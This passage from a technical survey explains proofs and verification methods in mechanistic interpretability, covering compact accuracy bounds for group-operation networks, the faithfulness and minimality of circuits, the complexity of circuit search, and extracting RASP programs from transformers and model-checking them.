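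The first factor is a weakness of the pizza method. When *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and every answer gets almost the same score. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). When *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's score where the main term is weak. The added term comes from the *x*/2 half of the ReLU, which the bound sets aside. The pizza formula fits the |*x*|/2 half alone with an *R*² of 0.99.

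So a trained network can resemble the pizza algorithm at one stage and the clock algorithm at another. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues more generally that the two algorithms are one mechanism, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. It bases this on comparisons of the shapes of the networks' internal representations, and presents it as a sign that networks trained on modular addition converge on a common solution.

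### A circuit for composing permutations

The study of permutations got all the way to an accuracy bound. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five objects. (The 2026 work on random networks also has a first author called Wu, but it is a different paper.) These networks are not transformers. They have no attention, only one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each of the 120 permutations has one list of learned numbers for when it is the input *x* and another for when it is the input *y*, and the logit of answer *z* is

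$$f(z\mid x,y)=b(z)+\sum_{i=1}^{128}u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big].$$

Two explanations of such networks already existed. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that the networks turn permutations into matrices, multiply the matrices and compare the product with each candidate answer. Another team based its explanation on *cosets*, blocks of related permutations such as the 24 that send place 2 to place 4. It proposed that a neuron stays near zero when the right answer is in its block, and otherwise raises the scores of permutations outside it. Both explanations describe real features of the weights, but neither is detailed enough to work out the network's answer.

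The simplest circuit that Wu and colleagues found can be restated without matrices. Suppose *y* acts first and then *x*, and the network has learned a number for each of the five places, $a_1$ to $a_5$. For each starting place *j* and end place *i*, there is a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a_{p}-a_{q}\big],$$

where *q* is the place to which *y* sends *j*, and *p* is the place that *x* sends to *i*. The neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends *j* to *i*. If the true composition does send *j* to *i*, then *p* and *q* are the same place and the neuron outputs exactly zero, so no neuron ever counts against the right answer. A wrong answer always meets at least one active neuron, provided the five numbers are different.

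With three places instead of five and learned numbers 0, 1 and 3, the right answer has a penalty of 0 and the five wrong answers have penalties of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. All 36 pairs of inputs give these same six penalties, in an order that depends on which answer is right.

The five-place circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons, one for each pair of places. A trained network combines several circuits of this kind, some built on sets larger than the five places. Some networks also use a small circuit that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. These circuits explain a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which found that networks learn some matrix representations far more often than others of the same size. One of the common representations needs 25 neurons, while a rarer one needs at least 100.

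### One forward pass and a distance

From an explanation of a particular network, the proof builds an *idealized model* that follows the described pattern exactly. Because its penalties are the same for every pair of inputs, so is its margin, and one forward pass measures it for all 14,400 pairs. (Wu and colleagues call this property *bi-equivariance*.)

The real network differs a little from the ideal one. For each pair of inputs, the proof bounds a *distance*: the most that any wrong answer's logit can differ between the two models, plus the amount by which the right answer's logit is lower in the real network. Suppose the ideal margin is 6, wrong logits differ by at most 2, and the right logit is 3 lower. The right answer still wins by at least 1. Hence

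$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \text{share of input pairs for which margin} > \text{distance}.$$

The distance bound comes from the overall size of the neurons' outputs and the differences between the two models' weights. Calculating it still requires going through every pair of inputs, but not computing 120 logits for each. In theory, this reduces the work in the slowest step by a factor of 120. In practice, the whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

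That comparison leaves out the search for the explanation. An automated procedure labels each neuron. Wu and colleagues describe its clustering step as fragile, so they ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because wrong labels can lower the bound but can't make it false, as with the largest-of-four proofs. But because of the search, nobody would use this method just to measure the accuracy of a network this small.

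All 100 networks are right on essentially every input, but the mean proved bound on their accuracy was 50.4%. About half the networks got a bound near 100% and the rest got 0%. The mean was 91.7% for the 55 networks whose weights fit the explanation. Since 0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 added almost nothing to the overall mean.

The method works less well for other sets of permutations. With four objects, 48% of the networks didn't fit the explanation, and with the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% didn't. Attempts to bound the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident the answers are, produced no meaningful bounds even for five objects.

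### Failed proofs as a diagnosis

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds departed from their explanation in one of two ways. In some, the learned numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ differed between neurons in the same circuit, so the neurons were no longer comparable and the symmetry broke down. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked the neurons for some pairs of places. The team speculates that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, much as the addition models approximate an integral.

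Ordinary checks would have missed this. The 45 networks give the right answers, as do the other 55, and all 100 show the regularities that both earlier explanations describe. Someone who had examined a few networks and tested only the behaviour of the rest would probably have concluded that one explanation covered them all.

Interventions on the weights, which are similar to ablation, can mislead in the same way. Earlier evidence for the coset account came from altering trained networks and checking that performance changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. The coset account can't hold there because 53 is prime, so the numbers modulo 53 don't divide into blocks of the required kind. The table gives mean accuracy over 128 training runs for each task.

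| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the lists for *x* and *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

Every change moved performance in the same direction in both columns. The absolute-value test shows that such a result can mean little. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the *x*/2 terms sum to roughly zero in these networks, so replacing ReLU(*x*) with |*x*| approximately doubles the useful signal. This makes a network that is already right more confident, for reasons unrelated to cosets.

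An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong result, but a correct prediction is weak support when other explanations predict the same result. Compact proofs can support an explanation strongly but refute it only weakly. A bound near 100% means that the real network stays close enough to the idealized model to give the same answer on nearly every input, which is hard to achieve with a wrong explanation.

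A bound of 0% is much less informative. The coset account got 0% on every network, yet its central observation is true and follows from the newer explanation. In the five-place circuit, a neuron receives the same number from every *x* that sends the same place to *i*. The coset proof failed because the account doesn't specify which values a neuron takes on each block, so the proof had to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues also concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. They wrote the proofs for both their own account and its rival, so the comparison was uneven.

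*Guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, a set of slides by Jason Gross, lists the principle that failure to find a compact proof implies a lack of mechanistic understanding. This is too strong, because failure may also mean that nobody has found the right inequality. In the addition models, the bound was ten times too large even though the integral described that half of the layer almost perfectly. A failed proof is still a good reason to look at the weights again, and doing so identified the misfits.

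Researchers have continued to disagree about whether networks learn finite groups through matrices or cosets. A forum post, *How a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compared the two accounts in a one-layer transformer and found no advantage for the coset account. The comparison did not fully settle the question, partly because the measurements on the trained weights were only correlational.

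### Deeper models

Both proofs rely on a pattern that people found by hand in one layer of neurons, for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck and tries to remove it with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers with a single short list of active features. In principle, one method could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

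The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If the crosscoder's description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ before layer *l*, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\ \le\ K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l,$$

where $t_l$ is the new error from predicting layer *l* from the features. With $K_l=3$, a new error of 0.1 per layer and a starting error of 0.1, the bound grows to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over four layers.

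In the MLP layers, part of the new error comes from multiple features feeding into the same neuron. A simple proof tracks only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Penalising the other features during training raised its share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%. In one middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a lighter penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the dominant feature remained at each neuron, compared with 10% without the penalty.

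The resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Nobody appears to have published a useful compact proof for a trained model with several layers of neurons. Gross's 2024 slides listed two-layer models as future work, and the crosscoder results suggest that automating the proof doesn't by itself stop the errors from compounding.

Ladner and Althoff can work with larger models because they prove something weaker than a bound on accuracy. They take networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model and bound the largest difference between the stand-in and the original over a region around a sentence. One type of stand-in, a *transcoder*, imitates an MLP layer using units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. Another, a *sparse autoencoder*, reconstructs the residual stream in a similar way. Ladner and Althoff form the region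 by replacing words in the sentence with synonyms. They build a new region at each layer from the activations that the altered sentences produce there, because verifiers can't yet carry one region through the whole model.

In GPT-2, the proved gap grows in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found larger differences there, so loose bounds are not the only reason. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bound as part of the objective reduced the proved gap by about 90%, but only two or three of a sentence's twenty strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest throughout the region. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

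## Proving which components are needed

An equivalence proof shows that a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning it gives the right answer on its own for every input in the domain. The proof would still hold if the circuit had an extra neuron that always outputs zero, so it doesn't show that every part is needed. Showing that requires a proof of *necessity*, which shows that removing a part breaks the behaviour.

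Hadad and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand to explain what "needed" can mean. The network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six nodes. Its output is the XOR of the nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

Because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$. A circuit here is a subset of the nodes, with every other node set to 0. It is *faithful* if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

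### Four kinds of minimality

| Kind | Requirement, besides being faithful | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some node breaks it | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 8 | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | 5 | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 | $v_1$ |

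Each kind is stricter than the one above it. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_6$ leaves it faithful. The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is locally minimal, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. The pair $v_2, v_4$ has no faithful part, but it is twice the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

The differences between kinds of minimality are easy to miss. Hadad and colleagues present the circuit of $v_1$ to $v_5$ as only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output.

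### What edge necessity proves

Edge necessity requires, for every edge, a witness input on which the circuit's answer changes when that edge is removed. If the circuit is also proved equivalent to its reference program, the original answer was right, so the changed answer is wrong and the circuit without that edge is not equivalent to the program. The two proofs together establish local minimality for edges rather than nodes. Somani does not claim that his circuits are globally minimal.

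Without the equivalence proof, edge necessity is a weaker result, because the witness might be an input on which removing the edge corrects a wrong answer.

Even with both proofs, removing two edges together may leave a working circuit, for instance if two heads make opposite contributions to the same logit.

A circuit that forms a single chain doesn't have this problem. Somani's GPT-2-sized quote circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding through one MLP and one head to the logits. Each edge has 640 witnesses among the 1,280 prompts. Half the prompts need a single quote and half need a double quote, so a circuit that gives the same answer every time once the chain is broken would fail on exactly 640. Breaking the chain in a second place shouldn't restore the lost information, so the circuit is probably subset-minimal as well.

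All of this concerns what the *circuit* needs. The full model may have another route to the same answer, just as the six-node network contains both $v_1$ and the pair $v_2, v_4$.

### What replaces a removed part

The choice of replacement value changed the number of witnesses in the eight-string example, and it can also reverse which of two components looks necessary. Suppose a logit is the sum of several components' outputs, and a component counts as unnecessary if replacing its output changes the logit by at most 0.5. Component *b* outputs 5 on the tested input, averages 5, and stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on the inputs of interest. Component *c* outputs 0 on the tested input and averages 0, but ranges from −3 to 3.

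| Replacement | Change from replacing *b* | Change from replacing *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Worst value it can take | 0.1 | 3 |

Using zero as the replacement value makes *b* look necessary and *c* unnecessary. Using the worst reachable value instead reverses both results. Sampling replacement values from other inputs can make *c* look necessary or unnecessary, depending on whether the sample includes values far from 0.

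The second definition of faithfulness by Hadad and colleagues, which covers every value that the network can produce on inputs from a continuous region *Z*, avoids this dependence on a sample:

$$\forall z\in Z:\quad \|f_C(x\mid \overline{C}=h(z))-f_G(x)\|_p\le\delta.$$

The circuit runs on a fixed input *x*, and *h*(*z*) denotes the activations of the excluded components when the full network runs on *z*. The circuit's output must stay within *δ* of the full network's output on *x*.

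All the replacement values in *h*(*z*) come from the same run, which affects how many nodes a faithful circuit needs. In the six-node network, $v_1$ passes as a circuit by itself because the other five nodes always XOR to 0 when their values come from one input. If each excluded node could take its value from a different input, $v_2$ and $v_3$ would no longer have to cancel, and the smallest faithful circuit would be the five nodes $v_1$ to $v_5$.

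The result also depends on the size of the region. If *Z* contains only *x*, the excluded components keep their original values, and even an empty circuit passes. A small region around *x* therefore tests whether slight changes outside the circuit matter, not whether the circuit could work without the information that the other components carry. In one experiment by Hadad and colleagues, the search returned an empty circuit, and they left that case out of the results.

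### Putting the network and circuit in one query

A standard verifier checks a property of one network's output, but testing faithfulness requires comparing two networks. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a *siamese encoding*, which joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network.

To check the circuit under input disturbances, they feed the same disturbed input to both halves and fix the excluded activations in the circuit's half, for example at zero. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than *δ*.

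Sharing the input can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the network computes 2*x* and the circuit computes 1.9*x*, for *x* between −1 and 1. Bounding each separately gives ranges of [−2, 2] and [−1.9, 1.9], which allow a difference of up to 3.9. With a shared *x*, the difference is 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.1.

To check the circuit when activations are replaced, they give the two halves different inputs. The circuit gets the fixed input *x*, and the full network gets an input *z* that can vary over the region. Connections copy the excluded components' activations from the full network into the circuit's half. The verifier compares the circuit's output with the full network's output on *x*, which they compute beforehand.

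Proving both properties at once requires running the full network and the circuit on the same perturbed input, and running a second copy of the full network on another input to supply the replacement activations.

### Searching for a small circuit

Hadad and colleagues describe three searches that work with any test of faithfulness, whether it uses samples or a verifier.

The *greedy* search starts with the full network and goes through the components once, removing each one if the rest still passes the test. A component kept early in the pass may become removable after later removals. The *exhaustive* version therefore repeats the pass until it can't remove any more components, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

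The binary search orders the components and looks for a point where removing everything before it leaves a faithful circuit, but removing the next component as well makes the circuit unfaithful. Such a point must exist because the full network is faithful and the empty circuit isn't. Each test halves the remaining range. The resulting circuit is quasi-minimal because the search has found one component that can't be removed without making it unfaithful.

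| Search | Most tests for *n* components | With *n* = 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | log₂ *n*, rounded up | 6 |
| Greedy | *n* | 34 |
| Exhaustive | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 595 |

On the six-node network, starting from $v_6$, the greedy search removes $v_6$ but then can't remove any of the other five nodes. A second pass doesn't help. The binary search first removes $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$ together, then finds that it can't also remove $v_3$. It returns $v_1, v_2, v_3$ after two tests. Here, the search with the weakest guarantee finds a smaller circuit than the other two.

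The greedy search gets stuck because adding a node can break a faithful circuit. For example, the circuit $v_1$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ makes it unfaithful. A test is *monotonic* if adding components never turns a pass into a fail. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit.

To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, and pick a component that only the larger one has. When the greedy search tried to remove that component, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, those components would have passed the test, so the search would have removed the component.

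Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test, which covers disturbed inputs and replaced activations together, is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement activations must include the region of disturbed inputs. The reachable activations must also be *closed under concatenation*, meaning that a single input in the region must be able to produce any combination that takes some activations from one input in the region and the rest from another.

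Closure is hard to satisfy. It fails if one neuron computes *x* and another computes −*x*, because both can equal 1 but never on the same input. It also fails in the six-node network, where $v_2$ and $v_3$ always have the same value. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking closure for their trained networks, so the subset-minimality of the circuits they found remains conditional on it.

### Blocking sets

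A monotonic test also lets us find the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Because the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of components that meets this requirement is a cardinally minimal circuit.

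Suppose a network with components *a*, *b* and *c* needs *a* and at least one of the other two. The search first tests the removal of single components and finds the blocking set {*a*}. The smallest collection that includes a member of this set is {*a*}, which isn't faithful. The search then tests pairs and finds the blocking set {*b*, *c*}. The smallest collections that include a member of each set are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, and both are faithful.

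If the search stops early, the size of the collection it has found is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If a circuit from the greedy search has the same size as this bound, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

The bound fails if the test isn't monotonic. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the full six-node network, so the method would give a lower bound of five, although $v_1$ alone is enough.

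### Experiments on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on four image networks, none of which is a transformer. Two classify small images, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). A third classifies German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others.

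The greedy search ran on batches of three images, with zero as the replacement value. One version removed a component if the correct class's logit stayed within a tolerance on those three images. The other removed it only if the verifier proved this for every image in a small region around each of the three. The verifier then checked the circuits from both versions.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled search | Share certified | Size, verified search | Time, verified search |
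|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sizes and times are averages per circuit. The sampled search took less than half a second. The verified search always produced certified circuits, because it only made removals that passed verification. Its circuits were modestly larger than those from the sampled search, with 2% to 26% more components.

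The low shares for the sampled search may partly reflect using only three undisturbed images. A search that also included disturbed images might have done better. The criterion covers only the correct class's logit, so a certified circuit could still give a wrong answer if another class's logit rose.

Another criterion tested on MNIST requires a circuit to keep at least half the original margin between the correct class and its closest competitor. The share of sampled circuits that passed rose to 73%, but the verified circuits were more than twice as large (12.0 neurons compared with 5.2).

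A stronger guarantee needs a larger circuit. When the allowed change to each MNIST pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the verified circuits explain little because they include most of the network.

In the experiments on replaced activations, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average replacements passed the verifier's check. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the verified circuits were also smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero replacement. This is probably because the verified search used activations from images close to the original, which disturb the network less than zeros do.

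The minimality experiments used 50 single MNIST images. Searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons takes up to 6,579 tests per image. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound exactly. In other cases, the collection from the blocking sets itself passed the test, which makes it a smallest possible circuit if the test is monotonic. The binary search finished first but gave larger circuits than the greedy search, unlike in the six-node example.

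### What carries over to transformers

The definitions and searches apply to any network that can be drawn as a graph, including one whose nodes are attention heads. The verifier doesn't transfer easily to transformers, because the siamese encoding doubles or triples the network's size and bounds on attention become loose after only a few layers. Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major challenges for verification.

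On a finite task, running the model can replace the verifier. Somani's small quote-closing task has 128 inputs. One could test a circuit by running it on each input and replacing the activations of the excluded components with those from every input in turn, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 runs. This would prove the claim over the whole task. It would also avoid the weakness of small regions, because many of the replacement activations would come from inputs with a different right answer.

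### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest circuit can take an impractical amount of computation even when each test takes very little. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this for multi-layer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of their problems is to find, for a given network, a single input and a number *u*, a circuit of at most *u* neurons that has the same output as the network on that input. This problem is NP-complete.

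Requiring agreement on *all* possible inputs makes the problem even harder. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all possible inputs means searching for a counterexample. A finite task with a listed domain is closer to the easier case, because one can run the circuit on every input in the list.

The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete, even for one input. But the binary search efficiently finds a quasi-minimal circuit for one input.

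The paper uses this result to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A popular method goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit has at least one component that matters but may also have many that don't, and these would be hard to notice without testing each component.

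These are worst-case results, and Adolfi and colleagues say they shouldn't stop efforts to interpret networks. Many of the problems for a single input can be translated into logic problems that good solvers can handle. Trained networks might also be easier to analyse than the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The greedy circuits that matched their lower bounds on MNIST are slight evidence that trained networks are easier.

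The problem's computational hardness matters little for the smallest transformers. A computer can check all 64 subsets of a graph's six edges, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to check this way.

### More than one right circuit

A circuit can be proven faithful and minimal without being the only such circuit. The six-node network has five subset-minimal circuits. One uses $x_2$ directly, while the other four recover it by combining $x_1$ with $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. These are different algorithms with the same output, and both kinds of circuit pass every test of faithfulness and subset-minimality.

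Several circuits can reproduce a small trained network's behaviour, and a single algorithm can match several different parts of the network's internal state. Each match can be perfect when researchers test it by copying activations between runs.

How much it matters that other circuits exist depends on what the circuit is for. If the aim is to predict or control the model's behaviour, any circuit that supports correct predictions will do. Finding out how the model *really* works is harder. One could adopt stricter criteria until only one explanation is left, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always leave a single explanation, since the network with components *a*, *b* and *c* has two smallest circuits.

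Adolfi and colleagues define a *necessary circuit* as a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so removing the set breaks all of them. In the six-node network, no single node is a necessary circuit, because the sufficient circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ have no node in common. The smallest necessary circuits are $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$. The network depends on each of these sets regardless of which sufficient circuit is chosen to explain it, but finding a small necessary circuit is also NP-hard.

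## Extracting a program from the network and checking it

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what those parts compute. Most circuits also cover only inputs of a single length. A program can describe the computation at every length, in a form that both people and verification tools can read. Extracting a program leaves the network unchanged, unlike installing a program head, which replaces part of it.

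### A small language for attention

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble the steps of a transformer. One operation selects positions, another combines the information at those positions, and a third applies the same function at every position. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a dialect called D-RASP, which combines information with a softmax-weighted average, as an attention head does.

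This three-line D-RASP program finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

At each position, the variable `token` holds a list with a 1 for the letter at that position and a 0 for every other letter. The first line averages these lists over all positions so far, with equal weights because the selector `s` is empty. For the string `abaa`, the result is 0.75 for `a` and 0.25 for `b`. The second line uses these averages as logits, so `a` gets the highest logit.

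Other tasks, such as copying a list of distinct numbers, need a selector. To copy 14, 23, 6, 9, a program can first record at each position the number just before it. After writing 14, it looks for the position where it recorded 14, finds 23 there, and writes it. This works because no number appears twice in the list.

### Translating the weights exactly

The residual stream is a sum, which makes an exact translation into D-RASP possible. In the first layer, each vector is a token's row of numbers plus a position's row. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part is a fixed table computed from the weights and gets its own line in the program. Later layers repeat the split for every route by which information could have reached them. An MLP becomes a single function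 of all the variables so far.

Huang and colleagues prove that this program produces exactly the same outputs as the transformer if every normalisation step is linear. Baroni and colleagues' work on removing normalisation prompted them to train a fixed scaling for each step and check whether the model's answers stay the same.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. A model with one layer and one head gives 13 lines. For the most-frequent-letter task, a one-layer model with four heads gave 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer gave 16,201,616 lines.

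To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a trainable gate on each connection. Training rewards closed gates and penalises changes to the model's output probabilities. They start with whole groups of lines, which avoids writing out millions of individual lines. They then try to replace each remaining table or function with a readable one from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, a person has to inspect what is left. Both programs for the most frequent letter shrank to the same three lines.

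The simplified program is no longer guaranteed to match the model exactly. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs. For an answer of several tokens, every token must match.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they found a model that still worked on the longer inputs, and they extracted a program for each of the eight. They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The best model worked on longer inputs for 14 of these, and extraction succeeded for nine of those 14. Extraction failed for all six tasks and languages where no model worked on longer inputs.

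These results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. But part of the connection comes from how the researchers measured success. They compared each program with its model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that breaks down after 50 may give erratic answers that no short program would reproduce. They repeated the simplification, using only short inputs, on six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on the longest inputs. It worked for three and failed completely for the other three.

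The connection between generalising to longer inputs and having an extractable program also has exceptions among models that differ only in random seed. In one copying task, all ten models generalised, but a program could be extracted from only seven. In a task with three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten counted as generalising, yet a program could be extracted from two.

One extracted program handles brackets nested at most four deep. It averages over the string to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the single start marker. For example, after a start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by 0.4, which is twice the start marker's share, so two brackets are still open. The program therefore allows either bracket next, but not the end of the string.

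By the same rule, the program would let `][` end, because the string has equal numbers of both brackets. Huang and colleagues used only well-nested strings, so this didn't affect their experiment, but it would be a problem for anyone using the program to recognise invalid strings.

### Proving a property at every length

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, is a more restricted dialect that works with exact counts instead of averages. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, present what they describe as the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. Their example recognises well-nested brackets of any depth with four rules:

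1. *Opens* is the number of opening brackets so far.
2. *Closes* is the number of closing brackets so far.
3. *Violation* is true if *closes* is greater than *opens*.
4. *Accept* is true if there has been no violation so far and *opens* equals *closes*.

The table shows the rules applied to `[]][`. The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because of the violation at the third position.

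| Symbol | Opens | Closes | Violation | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| `]` | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| `]` | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | no | no |

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count, for example, is defined as the previous count, plus one if the current symbol matches. They check the translated program with Kind 2, a *model checker* for Lustre, which calls an SMT solver to look for a stream that violates a stated property.

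A model checker can prove a claim for strings of every length by induction, which needs only a first step and a general step. Suppose the claim is that every string the bracket program accepts has an even length. At the first position, *opens* and *closes* sum to 1. Each further symbol raises exactly one of them by 1, so their sum always equals the length so far. The program accepts only when the two counts are equal, so the length of an accepted string is twice *opens*, which is even.

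The method can check whether a program accepts at least one string, whether one program accepts every string that another accepts, and whether two programs accept the same strings. For the last two checks, both programs read the same stream, and the checker compares their decisions where the string ends. If a property fails, the checker returns a string that shows the failure.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 18 benchmark languages. For each language, they started from a known program and searched for a smaller one that accepts the same strings. Whenever the checker found a string on which the two programs differed, they added it to the examples and searched again. The search succeeded within the 300-second limit for 15 languages. For each of these, checking took 10 to 91 seconds in total, or roughly two to four seconds per round. In a second test, the new program had to fit a set of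 labelled examples and accept only strings that a partial specification allowed. This succeeded for 11 languages.

Without the checker, the search found a program for well-nested brackets that misclassified 0.5% of held-out strings.

These programs came from the literature or from the search, not from trained networks. Someone could in principle extract a D-RASP program and translate it into C-RASP for checking. Huang and colleagues prove that the two dialects can express the same functions if the D-RASP program doesn't use positions, its tables contain only logarithms of positive fractions or minus infinity, and the program rounds its results to a fixed precision. Their proof assumes that the program rounds down, so that a small negative number never becomes zero. Rounding to the nearest value could turn such a number into zero, which might make a comparison between two counts wrong.

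A proof about the extracted program would also be weak evidence of how the network behaves on very long inputs, because Huang and colleagues measured agreement between the program and the network only on random samples up to length 150.

### Questions with no general procedure

No model checker can answer every question about inputs of unlimited length. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language, such as one with no strings, so no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A checker can still prove many individual properties, as Kind 2 did, but for some programs it will run forever or give up.

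Jiang and colleagues cite *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025), among the works showing that verifying transformers is also undecidable. Verification is decidable, but NP-complete, for the networks with a fixed number of inputs that most verifiers handle.

A maximum input length makes questions about a transformer's answers decidable, but a two-token vocabulary and a maximum length of 150 already give about 10⁴⁵ strings to run.

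### Checking a program against a surrogate

Some circuits contain attention that a solver can't handle directly, so Somani fits a small ReLU network, called a *surrogate*, to the circuit's answers. A solver then looks for an input on which a proposed program and the surrogate disagree. If the surrogate matches both the circuit and the program on every input in the domain, then the program matches the circuit on all of those inputs.

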